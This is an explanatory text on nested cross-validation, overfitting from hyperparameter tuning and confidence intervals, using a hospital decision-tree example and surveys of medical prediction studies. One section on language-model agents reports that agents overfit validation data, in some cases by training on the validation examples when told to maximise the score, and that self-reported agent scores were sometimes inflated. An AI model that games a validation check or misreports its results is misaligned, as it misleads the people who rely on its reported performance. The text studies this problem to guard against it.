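Simple cross-validation was barely biased after tuning here, although tuning should make it too optimistic as well. Without tuning, it underestimated R² by a median of at least 0.059, as expected when each model trains on fewer rows. After tuning, the estimates moved closer to the result on new data, and the largest optimistic gap was 0.018. For RMSE, the gaps were about the same with and without tuning.

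The design probably explains part of this. The imitated manual user chose options by training error, so the winner was not picked for being lucky on the cross-validation folds. The automated searches chose by cross-validation, but they compared trees at most four levels deep on several hundred rows, and such trees tend to make similar predictions. Sauer and colleagues do not generalise from this one project and still advise against simple cross-validation after tuning, because an analyst cannot know beforehand whether it will be harmless.

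Sauer and colleagues computed nested estimates for the two automated searches, with ten outer and two inner folds. The estimates were pessimistic for R², as expected, but surprisingly optimistic for RMSE. Simple cross-validation was optimistic for RMSE even without tuning, by a median of up to €2.32 per day.

This happened because the rows were not independent. The 1,449 phases came from 705 episodes of care provided by nine home-care teams, and random splits often put phases from the same episode into both the training and the test data. This made the trees look better on the second half of the data too, but it raised the cross-validation estimates slightly more, because the folds shared more episodes with their training parts.

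When Sauer and colleagues split the data by team in the settings without tuning, the optimism in RMSE disappeared. But with only nine teams of different sizes, the results varied so much that they did not think tuning on such splits was reasonable.

The imitation was also more constrained than a real session, because its list of options was fixed from the start. A program that follows fixed rules could run inside an outer loop, but Sauer and colleagues left nested estimates out of the manual procedures because real users can seldom produce them.

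### Unnoticed overfitting in brain data

Data without any signal can show the effect of a longer search. In *I tried a bunch of things*, Hosseini, Powell and colleagues (2020) used recordings of electrical brain activity from 24 people who had watched streams of letters and looked for digits. The classifier had to tell whether one or two digits had appeared, but Hosseini and colleagues shuffled the labels so that the recordings held no information about them.

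In their first experiment, they set aside 12 of the people, tried 40 classifier configurations on the other 12 with five-fold cross-validation, and kept the best. They repeated this 1,000 times with new shuffles. The chosen configuration's c statistic averaged 0.516 on the people used for tuning and 0.500 on those set aside.

The gain of 0.016 is an average over many combinations of training time and test time, so it can hide larger gains at some of them. In one example that Hosseini and colleagues selected, the winning classifier seemed to detect the digits long after they had left the screen, and the pattern was statistically significant. Memory researchers would commonly take such a result as evidence that the brain was retaining what it had seen.

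The second experiment is closer to a long manual session, because each step built on the last success. A program assigned weights to 64 frequency bands of the signal. In each of 400 rounds, it tried ten variants of the weights and kept the one with the best average over repeated splits as the starting point for the next round. The final result on the tuning data was significantly better than chance in all 16 runs. On the 15% of trials set aside, it was significant in one run, about what a 5% threshold produces by luck.

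Hosseini and colleagues call this over-hyping, short for overfitting of hyperparameters. They think it is widespread in neuroscience and usually unintentional, because researchers assume that cross-validation protects them. It is hard to spot in a published paper because authors typically describe only the final analysis. Both experiments used programs in place of people, so they show how the error arises but not how often researchers make it.

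### Turning a session into a procedure

An analyst who has tuned by hand can write all the options into a search space and let a program choose among them, so that the outer loop can repeat the choice. This works only if she includes the options she rejected. If she tried 60 options on data without signal and scripts only the best one, the search space has one entry, every outer fold selects it, and the nested estimate on the same folds equals the old tuning score. In the earlier example, that score was an error of about 42% for a tree that is wrong half the time. With all 60 options in the script, the estimate would average 50%.

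Some optimism can remain even with a complete list. She listed the column for missing readings because she saw a pattern among misclassified patients, and those patients will turn up in the outer test folds. The correction is exact only for options she would have listed without seeing any results. Similarly, Hosseini and colleagues point out that pilot runs leak information if they influence the search range before the analyst splits the data.

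Software can log the configuration and score of every run, which makes the complete list possible without relying on memory. The number of runs also gives readers a rough idea of the possible optimism. If the log contains 60 cross-validated runs on 200 patients, the worst case is about 8 points by the earlier calculation. But the log contains only the options she tried and their scores, so it cannot replace her judgement on a new training part. For users who cannot automate their tuning, Sauer and colleagues ask that manual tuning at least be reproducible, free of errors and based on resampling scores.

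With preregistration, the analyst makes all the decisions before the session. She posts a complete analysis plan on a public server, which time-stamps it. If the plan fixes every hyperparameter, ordinary cross-validation gives a fair estimate and can use all 200 patients. In a stricter form, the Registered Report, reviewers assess the plan before the analysis and the journal publishes the result whatever it is.

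The analyst has to give up tuning by trial and error, but she can still preregister an automated search, with its search space and stopping rule, and repeat it on each outer training set. Sauer and colleagues recommend Hofman and colleagues' preregistration template for predictive modelling. If she finds an unforeseen problem, such as one ward having recorded missing sodium values as 999, she has to depart from the plan and say so. A time stamp also cannot prove that she had not already experimented with the data, so the method relies on her good faith.

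Hosseini and colleagues also describe blind analysis, which physicists adopted after several false discoveries. The analyst scrambles the outcome labels, adds an artificial signal to some of the cases, and adjusts the analysis until it detects that signal. She restores the true labels only after that. She can use all the data and try as many changes as she likes, but settings that suit an artificial signal may not suit the real one.

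### Keeping patients back for one test

With a permanent holdout, the analyst doesn't need a record of her tuning session. She can tune on 140 patients however she likes, as long as she tests the finished tree that the doctors will use only once on the other 60. Hosseini and colleagues call this holdout a lock box and consider it the best choice when people do part of the tuning by hand.

Sauer and colleagues distinguish this from a temporary holdout, where the analyst tests one model and then trains the final model on all the data. Authors use "holdout" or "split-sample" for both, so readers often cannot tell whether the reported error was measured on the final model.

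Holding out 60 patients leaves fewer to train the model, and the test is still imprecise. Sauer and colleagues accept that loss only when data are plentiful or when repeating the development is too expensive or impossible. Manual tuning meets the second condition, but 60 is a large share of 200 patients. The hospital would do better to let the analyst use all 200 and then test the tree on patients discharged afterwards. Hosseini and colleagues accept newly collected data as equivalent to a lock box. The hospital would have to wait for those patients, and then 30 more days to learn who came back.

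The reserve also works only once, because an analyst who changes the tree and tests it on the same 60 patients again is tuning on them. Hosseini and colleagues insist on new data for a second test, not a reshuffle of the old data. They also describe a method by Dwork and colleagues that lets the analyst use the same holdout several times. The analyst sees the holdout score only when it differs significantly from the tuning score, and then with random noise added. This limits the error, but measuring its actual size still requires a second, untouched holdout.

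### When a language model does the tuning

A language-model agent, which writes and runs code on its own, can also tune by trial and error. Unlike the analyst, a fresh agent carries over nothing from an earlier run except what the user puts in its prompt (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*). The hospital could start a new agent for each outer fold, give it only the 160 training patients, and test its tree on the other 40. A sixth agent would build the final model from all 200 patients.

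Agents need such a test when data are scarce. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent tried to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent had results from six models, scored each idea by leaving out one model at a time, and revised its method after seeing the error. Over 34 versions, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. The error on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

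The gap between validation and holdout scores can be small when there is plenty of validation data. Bertran and colleagues had agents based on Claude develop models for eight tasks, in some cases over several hundred rounds. The validation sets held at least 5,000 cases, or five million tokens of text for the language task, and validation and holdout scores stayed close throughout. In a second set of runs, the agents were told only whether each new model beat the best so far, and they did as well or slightly better on all eight tasks.

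The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. For several tasks, the researchers also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. In 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was then more than 10% better than the holdout score, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples.

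The scoring method also matters. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments with agents in data-science competitions, where choosing each agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that gain is luck, since the best of many test scores is itself too high. In the earlier systems, agents could report their own scores, program errors sometimes inflated the results, and candidates were scored on different random splits.

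Hambardzumyan and colleagues fixed the splits once, hid the labels, scored every candidate outside the agent's reach, and kept separate data for the final choice. They concluded that noisy scoring, rather than memorised data, had caused the earlier overfitting. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) reports an extremely small difference between choosing by validation score and choosing by test score under the same protocol.

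Instructions alone may not be enough. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested several ways to narrow the gap, including strict validation rules in the prompt. Adding an initial baseline round narrowed it most but also lowered the agent's best performance. The experiments were too small for firm conclusions.

Bertran et al. and Hambardzumyan et al. tested their agents on fixed holdouts, which is reasonable with thousands of cases. With 200 patients, the hospital would have more reason to rotate the test set. It would need to write the prompt before anyone had explored the full data, because advice such as "mark the missing blood pressures" would pass on what the analyst had learned from the test patients. It would also have to use the same model, prompt and time limit in all six sessions. Bertran et al. add that a language model may have memorised public data sets during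 training, a risk that is much smaller for private hospital records.

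## Which model does the nested estimate describe, and how precise is it?

The hospital's first nested run gave an error of 28.5%. If the program repeats the outer loop with new random folds, it tunes on five new groups of 160 patients and may select different configurations. Suppose the second run gives the results in the table below. The last column is the share of all future patients that each tree would misclassify, which nobody at the hospital can observe.

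| Tree | Training patients | Configuration | Errors on 40 held-out patients | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer fold 1 | 160 | leaf of 10, median | 8 (20.0%) | 27.5% |
| Outer fold 2 | 160 | leaf of 14, mean | 13 (32.5%) | 26.4% |
| Outer fold 3 | 160 | leaf of 21, mean | 10 (25.0%) | 28.1% |
| Outer fold 4 | 160 | leaf of 7, random value | 12 (30.0%) | 29.3% |
| Outer fold 5 | 160 | leaf of 16, median | 11 (27.5%) | 26.7% |
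| Final model | 200 | leaf of 12, median | not tested | 26.2% |

The final model is unchanged, because the search on all 200 patients does not depend on the outer folds. None of the five outer searches picked the final model's configuration. Together, the five trees make 54 errors on the 200 patients, so the new nested estimate is 27.0%.

The 27.0% estimates the average error of the trees that the search produces from 160 patients. It is not the error of any one tree in the table, and the five trees differ in both their training patients and their settings. The 28.5% from the first run estimates the same quantity and differs only because the patients fell into different folds.

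Krstajic and colleagues call the full recipe for choosing a model (the grid of candidates, the number of folds and the number of repeats) the cross-validation protocol, and they treat the nested estimate as describing the model and protocol together. In their example, one analyst tunes a support vector machine over three values of a hyperparameter and another over seventeen, and both end up with the same value and so the same model. Their nested estimates will generally differ, because the two searches may select different values in the outer folds. The model has only one true error, so the estimate cannot be a property of the model alone.

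Simple resampling has the advantage of testing the final model's settings. If the hospital fixes leaves of at least 12 with the median and cross-validates that configuration, every tree it tests has those settings. Sauer and colleagues point out that nested resampling does not guarantee this, which makes its result harder to interpret. But in simple resampling, the test patients' data were also used to choose the settings, and drawing new folds for the evaluation does not fix this. Nested resampling keeps its test patients out of the tuning, but neither method tests the final tree itself.

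### Four misreadings

Some analysts deliver the tree from the outer fold with the lowest error, which in the table is fold 1 at 20.0%. But when the true error is about 27%, an error rate measured on 40 patients has a standard error of 7 points. If the five trees were equally good and their results independent, the lowest of the five error rates would be about 8 points too low on average, which is roughly what happened. The tree from fold 2 did worst on its held-out patients but has the lowest true error of the five. Delivering the tree from one fold would also leave 40 of the hospital's patients out of training, with no benefit.

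Letting all five trees vote on each new patient would probably work better than using one of them. However, the outer loop tested only single trees, so the hospital would need another outer loop around the voting procedure to estimate that procedure's error.

The nested estimate also doesn't describe a model built by averaging the chosen settings, because averaging is a new selection rule that the outer loop did not evaluate. The mean leaf size in the table is 13.6, but the ways of filling gaps have no mean, and mean and median filling tie for most common. Even if every setting could be averaged, the result might be a combination that no search scored, and a leaf size that does well with one way of filling gaps may not do well with another.

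Averaging the scores is a sound way to use several rounds of tuning. Krstajic and colleagues repeat the tuning cross-validation 50 times with new random folds, average the 50 scores of each configuration, and pick the configuration with the lowest average. To show why one round is not enough, they predicted the toxicity of 322 chemical compounds with a regression whose number of components had to be chosen. Fifty separate rounds on the same data chose anywhere from 10 to 15 components. The most common choice was 13, in 23 rounds, and it also had the lowest average score. If the hospital adopts this rule, the program has to apply it in every outer fold as well as in the final search.

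The final tree's own score may be close to 27.0%, but it can differ because that tree has more training patients than the five trees, has its own configuration, and depends on which 200 patients happened to be sampled. Only a direct test, such as a permanent holdout, measures the final tree's performance.

The last mistake is to use the estimate to guide further tuning. If the hospital dropped random filling from the search because the tree from fold 4 did poorly, the outer test patients would have helped shape the search, and a new nested estimate would no longer be fair. The hospital can still run the planned final search after the outer loop, because the outer loop's result changes nothing in that search.

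Rerunning the same code with different random seeds can also mislead if the analyst reports only the lowest error. Krstajic and colleagues ran nested cross-validation 50 times with the same method on the same 79 compounds, predicting which ones cross from the blood into the brain. The estimated error ranged from about 13% to 23%.

### When the searches choose different settings

If the searches in different outer folds choose different settings, many settings may be about equally good, which is harmless for prediction. The search may also be unstable, so that the choice depends on a few patients and some of the chosen settings are clearly worse than others.

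A simulation in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* fits a regression to 100 signals, with a penalty that keeps the fitted curve smooth. The error rises when the penalty is too large but hardly changes below that point. Different methods for choosing the penalty can therefore select quite different values and still give nearly the same predictions.

The spread of the chosen values does not show whether those values would perform about equally well. For the 79 compounds, the penalty chosen in 50 rounds of cross-validation ranged from 0.09 or less to 0.28 or more. For a set of 4,335 compounds, used to predict which ones cause mutations, it ranged from less than 0.0016 to more than 0.0042. Both ranges are roughly threefold. Yet the nested estimates for the larger set fell within a narrow interval, and Krstajic and colleagues concluded that dropping a random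 tenth of those compounds would hardly change the quality of the models. The larger data set would give steadier error estimates in any case, so the comparison does not prove that its settings were interchangeable. It does show that error estimates can be steady even when the chosen settings vary.

The spread of the outer errors doesn't help much either. The five results in the hospital's table run from 20.0% to 32.5%, a gap of 12.5 points. If all five trees had a true error of 27%, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 16 points between the best and worst results on 40 patients each.

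The scores that the program already has give a better comparison of the configurations. The final search scored all 60 configurations on the same 200 patients, and the winner made 48 errors. Suppose that the five configurations chosen in the outer folds made between 49 and 52. Two similar trees might differ in whether they are right on only 20 of the 200 patients. If the trees were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the correct one on each of those 20 patients, and the difference in errors would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 (the square root of 20). A gap of one to four errors could easily arise by chance, so these scores don't show that any of the six configurations is better than the others.

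If one of the five had made 65 errors in the final search, the outer search that chose it probably did so because it happened to score well on those 160 patients. The hospital can check whether the search is unstable by repeating the tuning on all 200 patients with new folds. If it is, configurations picked in one round will score badly in the next. Averaging scores over repeated rounds helps, and so does a shorter list of candidates. The hospital can also run the software's default configuration through the same outer folds, provided it planned to do so beforehand. If the default does as well as the tuned trees, the search is not worth the extra computation.

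When many settings are about equally good, some analysts prefer the simplest. The one-standard-error rule, which Breiman and colleagues introduced for decision trees in 1984, picks the simplest model whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. Krstajic and colleagues agree with the aim but found that the standard error shrinks with every repeat of cross-validation, until the rule has no effect. They think the rule needs a new definition for repeated cross-validation.

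When the error curve is flat, the hospital can report the error of the trees its search produces, but it has no grounds to claim that 12 is the right minimum leaf size or that filling in missing values with the median is better than using the mean.

The report should therefore describe the search as fully as the result, including the 60 candidates, the folds in each loop, the number of repeats, and the rule for choosing a candidate and breaking ties. It should list the configuration chosen in each outer fold next to the final one, with their scores in the final search. It should also make clear that the estimate describes the procedure, for example: "Tuning and training a tree in this way on 160 patients gave an average error of 27.0% on held-out patients. The final tree, tuned and trained on all 200, was not tested separately."

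### The error of the model in hand

Even without tuning, cross-validation is a weak guide to whether a particular model turned out better or worse than average. Bates and colleagues proved this for ordinary linear regression with squared error, assuming that the outcome is a linear function of the features plus normally distributed noise.

1. Training estimates the coefficients of the linear function. The true error of the fitted model depends on the training data only through these estimated coefficients. If they happen to be far from the true ones, the model is poor.
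2. The cross-validation estimate does not depend on the coefficients. If someone added a linear function of the features to every outcome, each fold's model would absorb the change, and every cross-validation error would stay the same. The estimate therefore depends only on the residuals, the differences between the outcomes and the predictions of the model trained on all the data.
3. In a linear model with normal noise, the estimated coefficients and the residuals are statistically independent, given the features.

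So, for given features, the cross-validation estimate is independent of the fitted model's true error. Bates and colleagues restate this with two data sets that have the same features but separately drawn outcomes. Cross-validation on the second data set estimates the error of the model fitted to the first exactly as well as cross-validation on the first does.

Let $\mathrm{PE}_X$ be the model's error averaged over all the outcomes that could have gone with the observed features $X$. Then

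$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\widehat{\mathrm{PE}}_{\mathrm{CV}}-\mathrm{PE}(\hat f_D))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(\widehat{\mathrm{PE}}_{\mathrm{CV}}-\mathrm{PE}_X)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{PE}(\hat f_D)\mid X)\big]$$

The left side is the typical squared distance between the estimate and the error of the model in hand. The last term is the variation in that error from one draw of outcomes to another, which the cross-validation estimate cannot track. This term is never negative, so by this measure the estimate is always at least as close to the average error as to the individual model's error.

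How much this matters depends on the number of features. If the number of features grows in proportion to the number of observations $n$, the variance of the individual model's error shrinks like $1/n$ and that of $\mathrm{PE}_X$ like $1/n^2$. $\mathrm{PE}_X$ is then almost the same as the average error over all training sets, and the correlation between the cross-validation estimate and the individual model's error goes to zero. If the number of features stays fixed while $n$ grows, the individual model's error and the average converge so fast that the distinction stops mattering.

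The same result holds for a holdout with a refit on all the data, for the bootstrap, and for Mallows's $C_p$, a formula that estimates error from the residuals without resampling. The proof covers only linear regression without a penalty. In simulations with logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found that the correlation between the estimate and the individual error was small, but larger than for linear regression. With a penalty on the coefficients, the estimate followed the individual error weakly. A tuned decision tree is even further from the theorem's conditions, so the clinician has no proof either way about her tree.

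### Why ordinary intervals are too narrow

The two nested runs at the hospital gave 28.5% and 27.0%, which shows how much the estimate depends on the random folds. Repeating the outer loop ten times and averaging would remove most of that variation, but not the uncertainty that comes from having only 200 patients. Baygin and colleagues note that repetition measures sensitivity to the partition and leaves out the variation between data sets.

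Krstajic and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest and highest of 50 nested estimates. For the 79 compounds, they read the resulting range of 13% to 23% as the range of errors that the chosen model may have on a large sample. This overstates what repetition can show. An error rate of 17% on 79 independent cases has a standard error of 4.2 points, which already gives a 95% interval from about 9% to 25%. The range also tends to widen with every further repeat, whereas a measure of uncertainty should not depend on the number of repeats. The range is still a useful warning against trusting a single run.

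The usual confidence interval assumes that the $n$ losses from cross-validation are independent. Their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$ gives the standard error, and the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side of the mean loss. With an error of 28.5% on 200 patients, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points and the interval runs from about 23% to 34%.

The losses are not independent, though, because each patient helps to train the models that predict the others. Let $v$ be the variance of one loss, $c_{\text{same}}$ the covariance of two losses in the same fold, and $c_{\text{other}}$ the covariance of two losses in different folds. The variance of the cross-validation estimate is

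$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{PE}}_{\mathrm{CV}}\big)=\frac1n\Big[v+\Big(\frac nK-1\Big)c_{\text{same}}+\Big(n-\frac nK\Big)c_{\text{other}}\Big]$$

The usual interval sets both covariances to zero. For the hospital, the bracket is $v+39\,c_{\text{same}}+160\,c_{\text{other}}$, so even very small covariances add up. If every pair of losses had a correlation of only 0.005, the true variance would be about twice the estimated one, and the 90% interval should extend 7.4 points on each side instead of 5.3.

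Bengio and Grandvalet showed in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (2004) that the two covariances cannot, in general, be estimated without bias from the same cross-validation run, because the average loss $\mu$ is unknown. The averages of squared losses, of products of two losses in the same fold, and of products of two losses in different folds have expected values $v+\mu^2$, $c_{\text{same}}+\mu^2$ and $c_{\text{other}}+\mu^2$. The weights in the formula add up to one, so combining these averages gives the variance plus $\mu^2$ in expectation. Weights that cancel $\mu^2$ must add up to zero, and then they no longer give the variance. An analyst who wants a better standard error has to run more than one cross-validation or make further assumptions.

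For the same reason, the standard deviation of the fold results is a poor measure of uncertainty. Suppose that the hospital repeats a split into 160 training and 40 test patients 50 times, and that the 50 error rates have a standard deviation of 7 points. Dividing by $\sqrt{50}$ gives a standard error of 1 point, and with 5,000 splits it would be 0.1, still from the same 200 patients. Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction in 2003, which Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues include in their comparison of 13 kinds of interval. With $B$ splits and a variance $s^2$ between their results, it replaces $s^2/B$ by

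$$\Big(\frac1B+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\Big)s^2$$

The added term does not shrink with more splits. For the hospital it is 40/160, or 0.25, and the standard error becomes 3.6 points. The correction is a rule of thumb without a proof, but it requires no extra fits.

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues found proofs that confidence intervals are valid only for estimates from a single holdout or from k-fold cross-validation, and those proofs concern somewhat different quantities from the ones analysts want. Bayle and colleagues showed in 2020 that, under certain conditions, an interval very much like the usual one becomes exact in large samples for the average error of the models trained in the folds. In the hospital's table, that is the 27.6% average true error of the five discarded trees. The guarantee does not cover the final tree's error of 26.2% or the average error of trees trained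 on other groups of patients.

Bates and colleagues measured how often the usual interval misses the true error of the model in hand. Their opening example used logistic regression with a fixed penalty to predict a yes/no outcome from 90 observations with 1,000 features, of which four mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals needed to be 1.6 times as wide.

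### Two procedures called nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues propose a better interval and also call their method nested cross-validation. It uses an outer and an inner loop to measure how far a cross-validation estimate typically lies from a model's true error. The pipeline is fixed, so the inner loop does no tuning.

The idea is to hold one fold out and to run ordinary cross-validation on the rest. This gives an estimate of the error, $\hat e_{\text{in}}$. The program then trains one model on all of the rest and tests it on the held-out fold, which gives a second figure, $\hat e_{\text{out}}$. The squared gap between the two has two sources. The cross-validation estimate may be off, and the held-out fold is small, so $\hat e_{\text{out}}$ is itself noisy. The size of the second source is easy to estimate from the held-out losses, and subtracting it leaves the first:

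$$\widehat{\mathrm{MSE}}=\text{average of }(\hat e_{\text{in}}-\hat e_{\text{out}})^2\;-\;\text{average of }\frac{s^2_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{out}}}$$

Here $s^2_{\text{out}}$ is the variance of the losses in the held-out fold and $n_{\text{out}}$ is the size of that fold. The square root of the result replaces the usual standard error.

Suppose the hospital had fixed its configuration in advance, and that in one outer fold the inner cross-validation gives 24.0% while the model makes 13 errors on the 40 held-out patients, or 32.5%. The gap is 8.5 points and its square is 72.25. The noise of the held-out fold accounts for 56.25, which leaves 16, or a typical distance of 4 points. A single fold is nearly useless for this purpose, since a gap of 2 points would have given a negative result. Bates and colleagues therefore average over 200 random divisions into folds. They also correct for the smaller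 training sets and keep the standard error between 1 and $\sqrt K$ times the usual one to rule out implausible values.

Their interval is for the error of the model in hand, although cross-validation has been proved to estimate the average error better. They chose this target because the distance from the estimate to that model's error can be estimated, and they know of no similar way to estimate the distance to the average. In the linear model, this choice makes the interval wider than one for the average error would need to be.

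The table gives some of their results. Each interval should miss the model's true error 10% of the time, and the last column compares the new interval's width with that of the usual interval.

| Data | Observations | Features | Usual interval misses | New interval misses | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, logistic regression | 100 | 20 | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Simulated, penalised logistic regression | 90 | 1,000 | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
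| Simulated, penalised logistic regression | 200 | 1,000 | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| Crime rates in US communities | 50 | 99 | 24% | 14% | 2.82 |
| Crime rates in US communities | 100 | 99 | 17% | 9% | 1.46 |
| Crop types from radar images | 100 | 174 | 12% | 9% | 1.52 |

The new interval's miss rate is much closer to 10%, though still too high in the smallest samples. A 20% holdout followed by a refit on all the data did worse on the real data. Its intervals were about twice as wide as the usual ones and missed the true error 19% to 35% of the time.

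The usual interval improves as the number of observations grows relative to the number of features. In a linear regression with 20 features, it had poor coverage until there were about 400 observations. The hospital has 200 patients and fewer features than most of these examples, but decision trees change more from sample to sample than linear models do, and Bates and colleagues did not test trees. If the widths in the table's simulated rows applied to the hospital, the margin around its 28.5% would be 6.5 to 8.7 points instead of 5.3. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues also note that there is no formal proof that the new interval is valid.

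The two procedures are easy to confuse because they share a name, so it helps to compare them for the hospital, with five folds each.

| | Nested cross-validation for tuning | Nested cross-validation for intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | tuned afresh in each outer fold | fixed in advance |
| Inner loop | compares 60 configurations and picks one | estimates the error of the one pipeline |
| Held-out fold | gives the reported error | shows how far the inner estimate was off |
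| Result | an error estimate without selection bias | an interval around an error estimate |
| Model fits | 1,806, including the final model | 3,000 |

An analyst who reads that a study used nested cross-validation has to check whether that means nested tuning or the interval method. The interval method does not correct the optimism of a winning tuning score. If the hospital tuned on all 200 patients and then applied the interval method to the winning configuration, the interval would be built around an error estimate that is too low.

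The two can in principle be combined by treating tuning as part of the algorithm. Each of the 3,000 fits then becomes a complete tuning run of 301 fits, for a total of 903,000. These take two and a half hours at a hundredth of a second per tree, and 52 days at five seconds per fit.

For some models there is now a much faster route to the interval. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, from September 2026, covers regressions whose predictions are a fixed matrix $H$ times the outcomes, such as ridge regression and smoothing splines, with squared error as the loss. For these models, the leave-one-out shortcut for linear regression extends to any group of held-out rows $I$:

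$$y_I-\hat y_I^{(-I)}=(\mathbf 1-H_{II})^{-1}(y_I-\hat y_I)$$

where $\hat y_I$ are the predictions of the full model, $\hat y_I^{(-I)}$ are those of a model trained without the group, $H_{II}$ is the part of $H$ that belongs to the group, and $\mathbf 1$ is the identity matrix. The interval method only ever leaves out one fold or two folds at a time. With five folds that makes 5 single folds and 10 pairs, so 15 fits for each of 200 random divisions, or 3,000. The formula replaces them all with one fit and some matrix algebra.

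The formula is not always faster than refitting, because its matrix algebra also takes time. It is clearly faster when the number of folds grows with the number of observations, as in leave-one-out schemes, where the saving is proportional to the sample size. With a small, fixed number of folds, its running time grows at least as fast as that of refitting. The paper gives a rule for predicting which method will be quicker from the numbers of observations, features and folds, and the measured running times agreed with it.

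The saving in computation makes it practical to calculate an interval for every candidate value of a penalty. In the simulated signal regression, the error curve was flat and the intervals were wide, so the data gave little basis for choosing a value. Such intervals tend to overstate the uncertainty about which of two values is better, because both are evaluated on the same observations and share much of the noise. They also do not account for the search, so the interval at the lowest point of the curve is still centred on an error estimate that tends to be too low because it was selected as the minimum.

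## How often do published studies report nested estimates, and why so seldom?

Two reviews together found nested cross-validation in 7 of 67 medical prediction studies. Rowe, Katzourou and colleagues (2021) reviewed 12 studies in *Machine learning for the life-time risk prediction of Alzheimer's disease*. The studies dated from December 2009 to June 2020 and used genetic variants to distinguish people with the disease from people without it. Eleven used some form of cross-validation, and two reported a nested form. *CT and MRI radiomics of bone and soft-tissue sarcomas* covers 55 papers on radiomics, which turns medical scans into large numbers of features. Five used nested cross-validation, and most of the others that resampled used ordinary k-fold cross-validation. The review found no resampling method in 21 papers.

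These are small numbers. Two out of 12 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 2% to 48%.

Some studies also do not need nesting. In the Alzheimer's review, seven of the 12 studies reported no tuning. Four of those seven used naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were unrelated and, according to Rowe and colleagues, needs no tuning. Of the other eight studies, which did need nesting, two reported it, three tuned without stating whether they nested, and three used methods that need tuning but described none. Even the four naive Bayes studies may have had something to tune, because many of the 12 studies kept only the variants whose link with the disease passed a significance threshold, and the thresholds ranged from 0.00007 to 0.05.

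Two larger reviews did not count the studies that reported nesting, but their results set an upper limit on the share. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, screened a random tenth of 24,814 search results from 2018 and 2019 and found 152 studies that developed a medical prediction model with machine learning. They judged that 76 of the studies had accounted for overfitting and optimism, that 59 had not, and that 17 gave too little information. Studies could meet this criterion by using a split sample, the bootstrap or cross-validation. Any study that reported nesting would presumably be among the 76, so at most half of the 152 reported it, and probably far fewer.

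In *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology*, Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2022) reviewed 62 papers from 2019 on predicting cancer patients' outcomes. To evaluate models within the development data, 25 papers split the sample, 15 used cross-validation, 7 used the bootstrap and 4 combined two methods. The method was unclear in the other 11. Three of the four combinations included cross-validation, so at most 18 of the 51 papers with a clear method could have used nested cross-validation.

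These counts may be out of date, since software can now run the outer loop with one command. Papers from 2025 and 2026 do report nested estimates, but a few examples don't give a rate. All of the counts are limited to medicine. *Reporting of Model Performance and Statistical Methods* (Weaver, Basmadjian and colleagues, 2022) is a protocol for a more direct count and contains no results. Reviewers would take a random sample of 100 clinical studies from 2019 and record whether the authors tuned on the data, whether their search was ad hoc, and whether they used nested cross-validation in a way that is as good as a separate test set. With a sample of that size, each figure would still be uncertain by up to 10 percentage points in either direction.

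### Papers that do not mention tuning

The best documented reason for the low counts is that an author who describes no tuning will not report a nested estimate of it. Besides the reviews by Dhiman and Rowe, *Predicting breast cancer 5-year survival using machine learning* and *Cervical cancer survival prediction by machine learning algorithms* counted papers that mentioned tuning.

| Subject of the review | Size of the review | Tuning reported |
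|---|---|---|
| Cancer prognosis | 152 models in 62 papers | 31 models (20%) |
| Alzheimer's disease | 12 studies | 5 studies (42%) |
| Breast cancer survival | 31 studies | 9 studies (29%) |
| Cervical cancer survival | 13 studies | 6 studies (46%) |

Studies often mentioned tuning without giving details. Few of the nine breast cancer studies explained how they tuned, but four of the six cervical cancer studies did. In the review by Dhiman and colleagues, the only detail given for six of the 31 models was "grid search" or a similar term.

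The missing descriptions could mean that the authors left every hyperparameter at its default, in which case simple cross-validation is fair and nesting would add nothing. Dhiman and colleagues found two models whose authors reported using default values, but for most of the others there is no way to tell. Authors reported a tuning method for only 12 of the 39 ensemble models (random forests, boosted trees and similar combinations) and 15 of the 71 models that were neither ensembles nor regressions. The latter group included 18 neural networks, which cannot be trained until someone chooses the number of layers.

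Comparing several algorithms and recommending the best is also a form of tuning, even if each one runs with default settings. Andaur Navarro and colleagues assessed 152 studies that developed 1,429 models, an average of more than nine per study. In the cancer review, 30 of the 62 papers named a best model, and 28 of those chose it by its measured performance. The reviews' counts of tuning exclude this kind of choice.

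An analyst might compare nine equally good models on 647 patients, the median number used to develop models in the cancer review, and pick the one with the lowest error. In the worst case, where the true error is 50% and the models' scores are independent, the chosen model's measured error will be about 3 percentage points below its true error.

### Cost, manual tuning and interpretation

Sauer and colleagues name the three drawbacks already described: the computation, the difficulty of nesting manual tuning, and the lack of an estimate for the final model. They derive these from how the method works and did not survey researchers on whether any of them is why they leave it out, but the reviews allow a rough check.

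Computing time is a weak explanation for the lack of nested estimates in most of the studies in these reviews. Half of the cancer models used data on 647 patients or fewer. The most common algorithms were classification trees (28 models), logistic regression (27) and random forests (23), which train in seconds or less on data of that size. Computing time could matter for the neural networks, which made up 18 of the 152 models.

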